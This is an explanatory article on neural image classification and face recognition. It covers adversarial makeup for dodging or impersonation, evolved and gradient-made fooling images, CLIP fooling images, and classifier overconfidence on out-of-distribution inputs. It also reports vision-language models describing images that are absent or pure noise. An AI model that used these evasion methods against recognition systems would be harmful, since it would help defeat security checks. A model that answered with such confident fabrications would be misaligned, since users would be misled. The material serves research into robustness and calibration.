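# Fooling face recognition with adversarial makeup, and what classifier confidence means on unusual inputs

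## How does a computer classify a picture and recognise a face?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "lion" or "motorcycle". A face recognition system decides whose face a picture shows by comparing it with stored faces. Both now mostly use neural networks, which compute their output using a very large set of numbers (weights) that developers adjust using example pictures. Both can fail in ways that baffle people. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made pictures that look to people like television static, and a good classifier of the time labelled one of them a lion with more than 99% confidence. Face paint can cause the reverse failure, in which a face recognition system finds no match for a woman whose friends would recognise her at once, or doesn't detect a face at all.

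### From pixels to a confidence

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A classifier puts these numbers through many layers. The first layer weights and averages pixels in many different ways, as *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, describes for networks that process faces. This produces a set of smaller images that contain coarse patterns. A non-linear function then transforms these images, and the next layer repeats the operation with other weights. Without the non-linear function, all the layers together would be equivalent to one big weighted sum. After many layers, the picture has become a list of numbers, called its features, that a person couldn't recognise as the picture.

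The last layer turns the features into one raw number for each class, called a logit. Each class has its own list of weights. The layer multiplies the features by those weights, adds up the products and adds a constant. A large logit for "lion" means the features line up well with the lion weights. Logits can be negative and have no natural scale.

To turn them into something that looks like probabilities, the classifier applies the softmax formula. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the softmax value of class $k$ is

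$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Take a classifier with only three classes, and a picture for which it computes logits of 2, 1 and 0.1:

| Class | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Softmax value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lion | 2 | 7.39 | 0.66 |
| Dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
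| Sofa | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |

The exponentials add up to about 11.21, and 7.39 divided by 11.21 is 0.66. The classifier's answer is "lion", and its confidence is the largest softmax value, 0.66. The softmax values depend only on the gaps between the logits, so logits of 102, 101 and 100.1 would give the same three values. Doubling the original logits to 4, 2 and 0.2 widens the gaps and raises the confidence from 0.66 to 0.86, although the answer is still "lion".

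### What calibration promises, and for which pictures

Since the same answers can come with higher or lower confidence, it takes a separate check to find out whether 0.66 deserves to be read as "right about two times in three". Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. In symbols,

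$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, since any single answer is either right or wrong. It also differs from accuracy. A program that picks one of ten equally common classes at random, and always gives a confidence of 0.1, is perfectly calibrated even though it is right only about one time in ten.

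To measure calibration, researchers sort a classifier's answers on test pictures into bins by confidence and find the gap between the average confidence in each bin and the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. If 50 answers have a confidence of about 0.9 and 40 of them are right, the gap is 0.1. If another 50 have a confidence of about 0.6 and 30 are right, there is no gap. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, is then 0.05. Guo and colleagues compared an old 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on a standard collection of small photographs. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

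All of this assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the training and test pictures come from the same distribution, roughly as if someone had shuffled one large pile of photographs and dealt it into two. A new picture from that pile is in distribution. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not contain, such as static, or an X-ray given to a classifier of animals. A classifier that is well calibrated on in-distribution pictures may be poorly calibrated on out-of-distribution ones.

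*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that accuracy and calibration both get worse as test pictures drift away from the training data, though in some newer families of models calibration decays so slowly that the loss of accuracy probably matters more. This is more reassuring about drift than about static, because accuracy only makes sense while the picture still shows one of the classes, and for static every answer is wrong. According to the National Academies, developers of face recognition rarely train their models on images from the place where the system will run, so the pictures it processes may also differ from its training data.

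### From a face to a match

A face recognition system usually uses a network to compute a description of each face, then identifies people by comparing descriptions. A plain classifier with one class per person would not work because the set of people changes. A company may hire someone on Monday and want the door to open for her on Tuesday, without having to retrain the network. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, divides the process into detection, feature extraction and comparison. Counting alignment and the final decision separately gives five steps.

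First, a program called a detector finds where in the picture there is a face and draws a box around it. RetinaFace is a typical current detector. The system then aligns the face by locating a few landmarks, such as the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It rotates and resizes the face so that these landmarks fall in standard positions, and crops away the rest. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face recognition benchmark, uses crops of 112 by 112 pixels, while a phone photograph may have 3,000 by 4,000. The National Academies note that individual hairs and skin pores disappear at such small sizes.

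In the third step a network converts the crop into an embedding, the list of numbers by which the system represents the face. *UFPR-PEs* uses 512 numbers, which is common. The fourth step compares this embedding, $x$, with a stored one, $y$, and the usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\text{match score} = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom treats each list as an arrow in space and multiplies the two arrows' lengths. The result is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With embeddings of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a match score of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a match score of 0.

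Finally, the system declares a match if the match score is above a threshold. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for a camera surveillance system, sets the threshold at 0.35, a value that its builders adjusted by experiment. A cosine of 0.35 corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees, which is unusually small in a space of 512 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. A match score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that two pictures show the same person. Each embedding in *City Sentinel* takes up about 2 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit into about 2 gigabytes of memory.

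The embedding network learns by being trained as a classifier. In *ArcFace*, the method used to train the networks in both *City Sentinel* and *UFPR-PEs*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort photographs by identity, with each person as a class. One of their training sets held 5.8 million pictures of 85,000 people. The last layer had a list of weights for each person, and the training used softmax much as described above, with two changes. First, Deng and colleagues scaled the weights and the embeddings to a fixed length and dropped the constant, so that each logit depended only on the angle between a face's embedding and a person's weights. Each person's weights therefore act as a centre for that person's faces. Second, during training, they added 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to the angle between each face and its own centre before computing the softmax. This makes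 a right answer harder to get, so the network has to pack each person's faces more tightly together and further from everyone else's.

After training, Deng and colleagues removed the last layer and kept only the part that produces embeddings. *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026), which applies the same method to heartbeats, explains that the last layer has classes only for the people in the training data, so it is no use for anyone new. The embeddings still work for strangers if the features that separate 85,000 people also separate others. Without the last layer, the running system has no softmax over identities, so the match scores for different people do not have to add up to one, and a face can match nobody or several people at once.

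The system can use its match scores in two ways. One-to-one verification checks whether a face belongs to a particular person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. It makes a single comparison and checks the score against a threshold. One-to-many search, or identification, compares a face with every embedding in a database and ranks the results, as when police try to identify someone in a photograph. Many operational search systems also discard candidates that score below a threshold. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests verification and identification separately.

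Both work very well under good conditions. The National Academies report that the leading algorithms of 2023 found the correct entry among 12 million mugshot identities in 99.9% of searches, using photographs taken mostly under ideal conditions. Accuracy falls sharply without standardised photography and a cooperative subject, so a system can miss people who are not trying to hide. In *UFPR-PEs*, match scores for the same person and for different people separated almost perfectly on clear frontal pictures, but overlapped heavily on pictures with covered faces, low resolution or profile views.

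### The vocabulary of attacks

Some people do make the attempt. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In the classic case, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the alteration is too small for a person to notice. Face paint is anything but small, yet it counts if its purpose is to cause an error. (Fooling images like the static "lion" are a neighbouring case, since they need not start from a picture of anything.)

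Dodging means avoiding recognition as oneself, as when a demonstrator whose photograph is in a police database paints her face and the search does not return her name. Impersonation means being recognised as a specific other person. For example, a thief might use makeup to unlock a colleague's phone. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes dodging as lowering the match score, measured by cosine similarity, with one's own stored picture, and impersonation as raising the score with the target's. Makeup can be used for either, as *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) notes in a review of earlier experiments.

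A face recognition system can match one face to two people, so an attacker who passes for somebody else (impersonation) has not necessarily escaped recognition as himself (dodging). A classifier gives only one answer, so there the first implies the second. Suppose the stored embeddings of the attacker and his target lie 100 degrees apart, and the attacker's face in makeup lands exactly halfway, 50 degrees from each. The cosine of 50 degrees is 0.64, so at a threshold of 0.35 the face matches both. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that when the attacker had no access to the model under attack, most of the digitally altered pictures that succeeded at impersonation failed at dodging.

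The other main distinction between attacks is how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see inside it. A researcher who downloads a public embedding network, for example, can calculate how each change of colour on a cheek would move the match score, and adjust the pattern accordingly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's output. Someone who holds a painted face up to a locked phone learns only whether the phone opens. Attackers often get round this by designing an attack on one model and using it on another. If the attack also works on the second model, it is said to transfer, as when a pattern that the researcher worked out on the downloaded network also defeats the phone. Whether a given pattern will transfer has to be tested, though two networks that learned similar features are likely to share some weaknesses.

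### Where makeup can interfere

Makeup alters the face rather than the digital picture, which makes the wearer's task harder. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to conceal identity in images, point out that a physical pattern has to survive lens distortion, sensor noise, colour correction and compression before it reaches the recognition network. Patterns optimised without allowing for these changes lose much of their effect. The wearer also cannot adjust the makeup for each change of camera angle or light.

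Detection is the first step that paint can disrupt. The artist Adam Harvey targeted it in his 2010 camouflage project, *CV Dazzle*, because a system that finds no face has nothing to align or compare. Paint that defeats a detector may not defeat an embedding network, and vice versa. John Magee, a computer vision researcher at Clark University, told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that hiding from detection and hiding from recognition may be two different goals. In principle, paint could also disrupt alignment. If it covers the eyes or suggests a false corner of the mouth, the system may rotate or crop the face wrongly.

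Even if detection and alignment succeed, paint can change the embedding by altering the pixels in the crop, which usually lowers the match score with the person's stored picture. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, painted patterns of this kind on 20 volunteers and found that the scores fell towards the threshold but often stayed above it. Some systems also check separately for makeup or masks, but according to the National Academies, this check does not always work.

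Face paint can lower a match score, but whether that prevents a match depends on the threshold the operator has set. If painted stripes lower someone's score from 0.70 to 0.40, a system with a threshold of 0.35 still declares a match, and a system with a threshold of 0.50 does not.

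## Can pictures that mean nothing to people be classified with near certainty?

Pictures that mean nothing to people can be classified with near certainty. Nguyen and colleagues wanted a computer to evolve pictures that people would recognise, and used a trained classifier's confidence as the measure of success. The confidence rose as planned, often above 99%, but most of the pictures looked like static or odd wallpaper. The researchers called them fooling images.

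### How the search worked

The experiments used two classifiers. AlexNet was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes using ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, and its top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs. LeNet, a much smaller network, was trained to identify handwritten digits using the 60,000 training images in the MNIST collection, and it misclassified 0.94% of test digits.

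The search was a black-box method that imitated natural selection. For each class, it kept the image that had received the highest confidence so far. At each step, the program picked one of these images at random, changed it at random and ran the classifier on the result. If the changed image scored higher for any class than the image kept for that class, it replaced that image. For example, a changed copy of the "starfish" image might score badly as a starfish but well enough as a jellyfish to replace the "jellyfish" image.

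The images such a search can find depend on how the program stores them. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and mutate independently, and the results look like static. The other encoding stores a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. A single mutation can change the whole picture, and the results tend to be regular because the network is built from functions such as the sine, which repeats, and the bell curve, which is symmetric. This encoding can produce pictures of real things, and visitors to a website called Picbreeder had already used it to breed recognisable objects by picking the pictures they liked best.

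Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, a white-box method. It calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the softmax value of a chosen class, shifts all the pixels slightly to raise that value, and repeats. Starting from the average of the ImageNet photographs plus faint noise, the method also reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. Penalties that favoured smoother images made the results easier to recognise but slightly lowered the confidence.

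### Digits, static and patterns

The search was very easy for digits. Within 50 generations, every run with the direct encoding had found, for each of the ten digits, an image of static that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. By generation 200, the median confidence was 99.99% with either encoding.

Nguyen and colleagues went on to ImageNet because the small training set might have explained the earlier results. Static was much less effective at fooling the network there. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, and static reached 99% in only 45 classes, so the famous static "lion" is an exception. The pattern-producing encoding reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations.

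For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence on ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs was 60.3%. The median was 86.7% when its answer was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. Higher confidence was therefore a sign of a right answer on ordinary photographs, and a user who had learned this from them would have assumed that AlexNet was also right about a typical patterned fooling image.

Many of the patterned images contained some trace of their class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Evolution only had to produce features that set a class apart from the other 999, not the whole object. Many images also repeated the same element. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that AlexNet responded to parts of objects more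 than to how the parts fit together.

The search did badly on dogs and cats, which make up many of ImageNet's classes. Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. AlexNet was trained on more pictures of dogs and cats than of, say, cars, and may have learned them better. Alternatively, the softmax formula may have kept the confidence low. An image that resembles a Japanese spaniel also resembles a Blenheim spaniel, and since the values must sum to one, neither class can get close to 100%. A classifier should be harder to fool with more training pictures if the first explanation is right, and with more classes if the second is.

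### Do other networks fall for the same images?

A fooling image made for one network can get the same label from a second, though much less often with near certainty. Nguyen and colleagues trained two networks of the same design from different random starting weights and tested each on the patterned images made for the other. On ImageNet, the second network gave the same label as the first for 64.4% of the images on average, but both networks were at least 99% confident for only 6.1%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, labels agreed for about a fifth of the images (20.7% in one direction and 17.3% in the other). With 1,000 classes, chance agreement would be around 0.1%, so the shared labels were not just accidents of one network, and the networks had learned some of the same features.

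This suggests averaging the confidence of several networks as a defence. Nguyen and colleagues tried it with three networks of different designs. After 4,000 generations, the evolutionary search had still found images for 231 of the 1,000 classes with an average confidence of at least 90%, and the median over all classes was 65.2%. An average of 90% requires at least 70% from each network, so the images for those 231 classes fooled all three. The search used the average to select images, so it attacked the group directly, which is a harder test of the defence than transfer.

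### Teaching a classifier what nonsense looks like

Adding a class for fooling images and retraining, another obvious remedy, didn't help. Nguyen and colleagues gave the digit classifier an eleventh class with 6,000 fooling images, evolved new ones against the retrained network, added 1,000 of those, and repeated this until they had trained fifteen networks. By the end, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images. The median confidence on newly evolved images dipped to around 75% in two of the rounds but was 99.15% for the last network.

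The same idea seemed to work on ImageNet. Training a new network with 9,000 patterned fooling images in a 1,001st class cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The added class had about seven times as many images as an ordinary class, and without this imbalance the training did not prevent fooling.

The new network had learned to detect the style of the pattern generator. When Nguyen and colleagues showed it 70 pictures from Picbreeder, which people had bred to be recognisable, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. Detecting that style gives no protection against meaningless images made in some other way.

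Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) tested this on newer classifiers in *SPOOF*. They first repeated the 2014 searches on AlexNet and got similar medians. They then ran the same searches on ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same general family, and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and relates the squares to each other. They also gave the searches more time.

Finally, they added a very simple search of their own. It starts from a black image, picks one pixel and one of its three colours at random, tries a random value, and keeps the change only if the confidence for the chosen class rises. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

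| Search | Tries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Static | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| Patterns | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Patterns | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| A few pixels on black | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

So the low figure for static in 2014 came mainly from stopping early. The vision transformer, the most modern of the three, was the easiest to fool with static. In the search that starts from black, the median image for ResNet-50 differed from plain black in only 1.25% of its pixel values.

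Retraining gave uneven protection. ResNet-50 became almost immune to static, with the median falling from 79.51% to 2.60%, but the few-pixel search still reached 99.72% when Gupta and colleagues allowed it 150,000 tries. On AlexNet, the median for patterned images fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%, a much smaller drop than in the original experiment. The training may explain the difference, since Gupta and colleagues describe theirs as fine-tuning, whereas the 2014 network learned all its classes together, with the fooling class heavily overweighted. Either way, a fooling class seems to protect mainly against the kinds of nonsense included in it.

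### Searching is different from drawing at random

All the results so far show that classifiers give confident answers to some meaningless pictures, and that finding such pictures takes little computation. They don't give the chance that a classifier will be confident about a meaningless picture nobody has optimised, because a search can find pictures that are extremely rare. Estimating that chance requires sampling pictures without looking at the classifier's response.

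A few weeks after the fooling images appeared, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, studied inputs that a person would put in none of the classes. They used an older name for these inputs, "rubbish class". Ideally, a classifier would give every class almost the same softmax value on such an input, or about 0.1 for each of ten digits. They counted it as an error if any class got more than 0.5.

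Their inputs were pure noise, with every pixel value drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. They drew 10,000 such inputs for the digit classifiers and 1,000 for a classifier that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, such as frogs and ships.

| Classifier | Task | Errors on noise | Average confidence on errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep network with softmax | Digits | 98.35% | 92.8% |
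| Same, with a separate yes-or-no output per class | Digits | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax on raw pixels, no hidden layers | Digits | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | Digits | 0% | none |
| Deep convolutional network | Colour photographs | 93.4% | 84.4% |

These classifiers gave confident answers to nearly every random input, so no search was necessary. Depth isn't essential to the problem, since a classifier with a single layer of weights also had it (third row). The radial basis function network didn't, because its units respond only to inputs close to a stored point, and noise isn't close to any of these points. Few people use such networks because they are hard to train for anything complicated.

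The errors were spread very unevenly across classes. The deep digit network labelled 45.3% of its errors as fives and none as eights. The photograph classifier labelled almost half of its errors as frogs and none as aeroplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. This explains why Nguyen and colleagues needed thousands of generations even though noise can fool a classifier nearly every time. They wanted an image for every class, and classifiers assign noise to only a few.

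Even getting noise classified as a chosen class took little effort on these small classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues took a noise input and moved it one step in the direction that raises the chosen class's score. On the classifier trained on the colour photographs, a single attempt succeeded 75.3% of the time on average. The hardest class was the aeroplane, at 24.7%, so producing an "aeroplane" would take about four attempts on average. They thought the elaborate evolutionary search was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet.

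These rates come from only one recipe for noise and from small classifiers with ten classes. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, as is usual for these digits, about two thirds of the values drawn from that bell curve fall outside the range, so no camera could produce such a picture. The threshold of 0.5 is also well short of near certainty, although the average confidence of 92.8% means that many of the errors were far above it. A classifier in daily use rarely receives any kind of noise. How often it confidently labels meaningless pictures depends on what people give it, which neither kind of experiment measures.

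A network can handle random noise correctly and still be fooled by noise that has been deliberately altered. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a deep digit network until it made no errors on random noise, with no loss of accuracy on real digits, but noise they had moved by a single step still fooled it.

### Do the pictures really mean nothing to people?

A fooling image is by definition one that people can't recognise. Nguyen and colleagues took it as evident that people couldn't recognise theirs, but someone who has just learned that the orange blob is a "bagel" may well start to see a bagel. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested the assumption in eight online experiments with 1,800 people. They told most of the participants that a machine had labelled the pictures, and asked them to guess the machine's label.

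In the first experiment, participants saw 48 of the patterned images from 2014, each with the machine's label and a random label from another image in the set. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and 98% of participants did better than chance. When participants chose from all 48 labels, 88% did better than chance. About the same share, 90%, did so when they were asked "What is this?" with the same 48 labels and no mention of the machine.

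The static images gave the most surprising result. Participants saw eight of them, along with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and had to pick the static image that matched. 81% of participants did better than chance, and participants matched each of the eight images correctly more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone noticed that very close inspection reveals a small "object" in these images, often near the centre.

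Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these percentages count people and reveal little about how often each person agreed with the machine. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing yields one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that, under this rule, about 45% of participants guessing at random would be counted as agreeing with the machine.

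In a reanalysis of the data by image, participants matched the machine on about 10% of the images in the 48-label experiments, or roughly five out of 48, compared with 2% expected by chance. None of the 335 participants matched it on as many as 24. For the static, average agreement was 29%, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Agreement also varied widely between images. The "chain-link fence" did look like a chain-link fence, but agreement on 21 of the 48 images was at or below chance.

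Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colours and rough shapes, and ran five experiments. In one, they changed the incorrect answer options for ten of the images. The "volcano" consisted of a bright orange curve, so they offered lighter, missile and table lamp as alternatives, all of which can contain one. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were similar, where chance was 25%. The network's confidence had been above 99% with all 1,000 classes available, including lighter, missile and table lamp.

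In another experiment, the researchers compared two patterned images from the same class, the one people had judged most like that class and the one judged least like it. People agreed with the network well above chance on the first and below chance on the second, although the network was equally confident about both. The researchers also used gradient steps against AlexNet and a newer network to make new images of static, and asked participants to pick the right one out of three. Agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image. It was no higher for images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks. Two networks picked at random agreed on the label of such an image more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternatives were similar.

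The reanalysis seems right about how much people understand of these images. Some patterned images do resemble their class, so calling all of them meaningless was an exaggeration. Part of the original finding still holds, though, because the static produced by gradient steps means nothing to anyone.

Zhou and Firestone distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing, and this is the most useful idea in the exchange for understanding confidence. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking that it is one. A classifier with a fixed list of classes and a softmax cannot express this distinction, because it must divide 100% among its classes whatever the picture. If it labels an orange curve a volcano with 99% confidence, the label may be defensible in the sense that the curve looks more like a volcano than like any of the other 999 classes, but a reader who takes 99% as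 the probability that there is a volcano will be badly misled.

### Models that compare pictures with captions

AlexNet and LeNet are now outdated, and many current systems have no fixed list of classes. CLIP, a widely used kind of model, learned from pictures paired with captions. One network turns a picture into an embedding, another does the same for a text, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, as with a pair of faces. An image search can use this score to rank a collection against any phrase. Users rely on a higher score meaning a better fit, even though the score is not a probability.

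Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, showed that a single image can outscore the real pictures for many different phrases at once. They started from a peculiarity of CLIP. Even when a caption fits a picture well, the score is only about 0.3, because the embeddings of pictures and those of texts lie in somewhat different regions. That leaves a lot of room above the real pictures, and perhaps some unnatural image could occupy it. For a set of captions $C$ they looked for the image $x$ that solves

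$$\max_x \; \min_{c \in C} \; \text{score}(x, c)$$

They raised the score of whichever caption currently fitted worst. Raising the average score instead might have matched a few captions perfectly without improving the rest.

The first targets were the titles of ten famous paintings. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. An unrecognisable image made by following CLIP's gradient scored about 0.54 with all ten titles, so CLIP would have ranked it above the *Mona Lisa* for "Mona Lisa". Random noise scored only 0.12 to 0.18, lower than any of the real paintings. Again, the image found by searching scored much higher than images drawn at random.

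Next they aimed one image at 25 ImageNet classes. It outscored all but one of the 1,250 test photographs in those classes (99.92%). In the other 975 classes, it still outscored 87.3% of the photographs on average, probably because many of those classes are related to the 25. A black-box version, which used only CLIP's scores to steer an image generator, outscored 97.92% of the photographs in the chosen classes. BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models of the same kind, were also vulnerable.

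As a defence, Freiberger and colleagues shifted the picture embeddings and the text embeddings towards each other. The image that had beaten 99.92% of the photographs now beat only 3.2%, but when they searched again using the shifted model, they found an image that beat 63.2%. They also trained a separate detector, which told doctored pictures from ordinary ones with 99% accuracy. It was trained on examples of one method, and the retraining experiments give some reason to doubt that it would work on another.

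Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) later improved the attack in *FoCLIP*. Their images look far more natural and score around 0.66 with the titles of the paintings. They also found that converting such an image to greyscale sharply lowers its score, and a check based on that drop was right 91% of the time.

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, instead made the images as empty as they could. They applied the few-pixel search to models of this kind, starting from a white picture and keeping each random change that raised its cosine similarity with a chosen phrase. After 50,000 tries per class, they had altered 0.29% of the pixel values on average. With phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, these almost white pictures scored 0.33 on average in CLIP, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the right class and 0.18 for a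 plain white picture.

Gupta and colleagues scored each nearly white picture against all 1,000 phrases, and the intended phrase ranked first for 94.1% of the pictures. They then mixed 1,000 of the pictures into a collection of 1.28 million real photographs. For 32.1% of the phrases, the top result was the nearly white picture made for that phrase. Control pictures with the same number of pixel values altered at random did no better than chance.

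CLIP's gap between pictures and texts can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv3, which learned from pictures without captions, was vulnerable too. For DINOv3, Gupta and colleagues aimed at the average embedding of real photographs of a class. The nearly white pictures were closest to the intended class in 85.8% of cases. They didn't clearly score higher than real photographs, because their median similarity was higher but their mean was lower.

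The most worrying test used BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. Gupta and colleagues took 500 chest X-rays with their radiology reports and made one nearly black picture for each report. In 91.2% of cases, BiomedCLIP scored this picture as a better match for the report than the patient's own X-ray. On a second collection, with captions from published articles, the share was 55.2%.

Compressing, cropping, blurring or resizing these pictures spoils the effect, and they rarely work on another model, even another version of CLIP. A picture held up to a camera would go through most of those changes, so the danger is in databases that let strangers upload files.

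### Models that answer in words

The newest image-and-language models, including the well-known chatbots, answer in words, so in principle they can write that a picture shows nothing, which AlexNet couldn't do. Gupta and colleagues gave one of their nearly black "X-rays" to such a model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and asked whether it was a lung X-ray. The model correctly answered that it was a black image with no diagnostic content, whereas BiomedCLIP had ranked the same picture above 500 real X-rays. This is only one example, and the question invited doubt.

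Other tests went less well. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) tested two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-OWL2, on images of pure noise, using questions whose right answer was always "no". The models mostly denied seeing particular objects. But their accuracy dropped by about 60% on average when the questions were about the context of the scene, or about what would be true if something in it were different.

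Some models will describe a picture that isn't there. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), the researchers asked several models which of four things was visible in an image, but supplied no image. GPT-5 answered "a person's arm", and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall. The question had no "none of these" option, and the researchers tried only two questions, so the experiment shows that this happens but not how often. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses the term "mirage" for such confident answers and adds that they are often correct, presumably because the wording of a question reveals a lot about the answer.

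Such models can also state a confidence when asked, but it may be no better than a softmax value. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) gives the example of a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto that the researchers blurred step by step. Claude named Kyoto at first, and its confidence fell sensibly from 90% to 80%, 75% and then 70%. At the next step it placed the scene at Lake Como in Italy, and its confidence rose to 75%.

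A model's answer seems to depend a lot on whether the question allows it to decline. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) asked models to sort noisy photographs into ten classes. When shown a cat almost hidden by noise, some of the smaller and older models answered "dog", "automobile" or even "person", which was not one of the ten. Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o-mini replied that none of the classes fitted. When Wang and Nalisnick added a sentence telling the models to answer "unknown" if they could not confidently classify the image, the smaller models also declined to choose a class.

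In another example, Qwen 2.5 3B, a very small model, was shown a tangle of random lines and asked whether this heart trace was normal or abnormal. It described a regular rhythm with all the expected waves and answered "normal". When it was allowed to answer "unknown", the same model replied that the picture did not resemble a heart trace.

Allowing a model to answer "unknown" is of little use when the model can't detect that an image is ambiguous. Wang and Nalisnick also used photographs of galaxies where human annotators disagreed about whether there were spiral arms. When a model was uncertain what an ordinary noisy photograph showed, its description changed each time they asked. Its descriptions of the disputed galaxies hardly varied, apparently because it had learned too little about galaxies to detect the ambiguity.

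## Why are classifiers confident about inputs unlike their training data?

Part of the reason is that the softmax formula compares the classes only with each other. The formula alone doesn't produce high confidence, which also depends on what training rewards and how the network's logits behave far from the training images.

### Softmax depends only on the gaps

If a classifier adds the same number $c$ to every logit, the factor $e^c$ appears on both the top and the bottom of the softmax formula and cancels:

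$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{e^{z_1 + c} + \dots + e^{z_K + c}} = \frac{e^c \, e^{z_k}}{e^c \, (e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K})} = p_k$$

Softmax gives "lion" a confidence of 0.71 when its logit is 12 and the logits of the three other classes are 10, and also when its logit is −8 and the others are −10. The softmax values are identical even if the first picture fits all four classes and the second fits none. They always sum to 1 across the four classes, so no probability is left for "none of these".

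Looking at the raw logits wouldn't solve this, because training doesn't determine their overall level. The standard training loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax value of the right class, so it also depends only on the gaps between logits. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026), a paper about a small model that picks the option that best fits a text, explains that adding the same amount to all of an input's scores leaves every prediction and training step unchanged, even if the amount differs between inputs. Training therefore sets no level above which an option counts as good enough, and four bad options can get exactly the same probabilities as four good ones.

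Still, softmax gives four equally bad options 0.25 each, which is low confidence. In one of Marín's examples, none of the three options fits a request about an alarm, and each gets about 0.33. High confidence requires one option to be less bad than the others. To reach 99%, one logit must be 5.7 above the rest with four classes, or 11.5 above with 1,000. This doesn't yet explain why a picture of nothing should produce such a gap.

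### Training separates the classes from each other

Most image classifiers are discriminative models, which learn $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given picture $x$, but not $p(x)$, the distribution of the pictures themselves. A generative model learns $p(x)$ too, so in principle it can detect that a picture is unlike anything in the training data.

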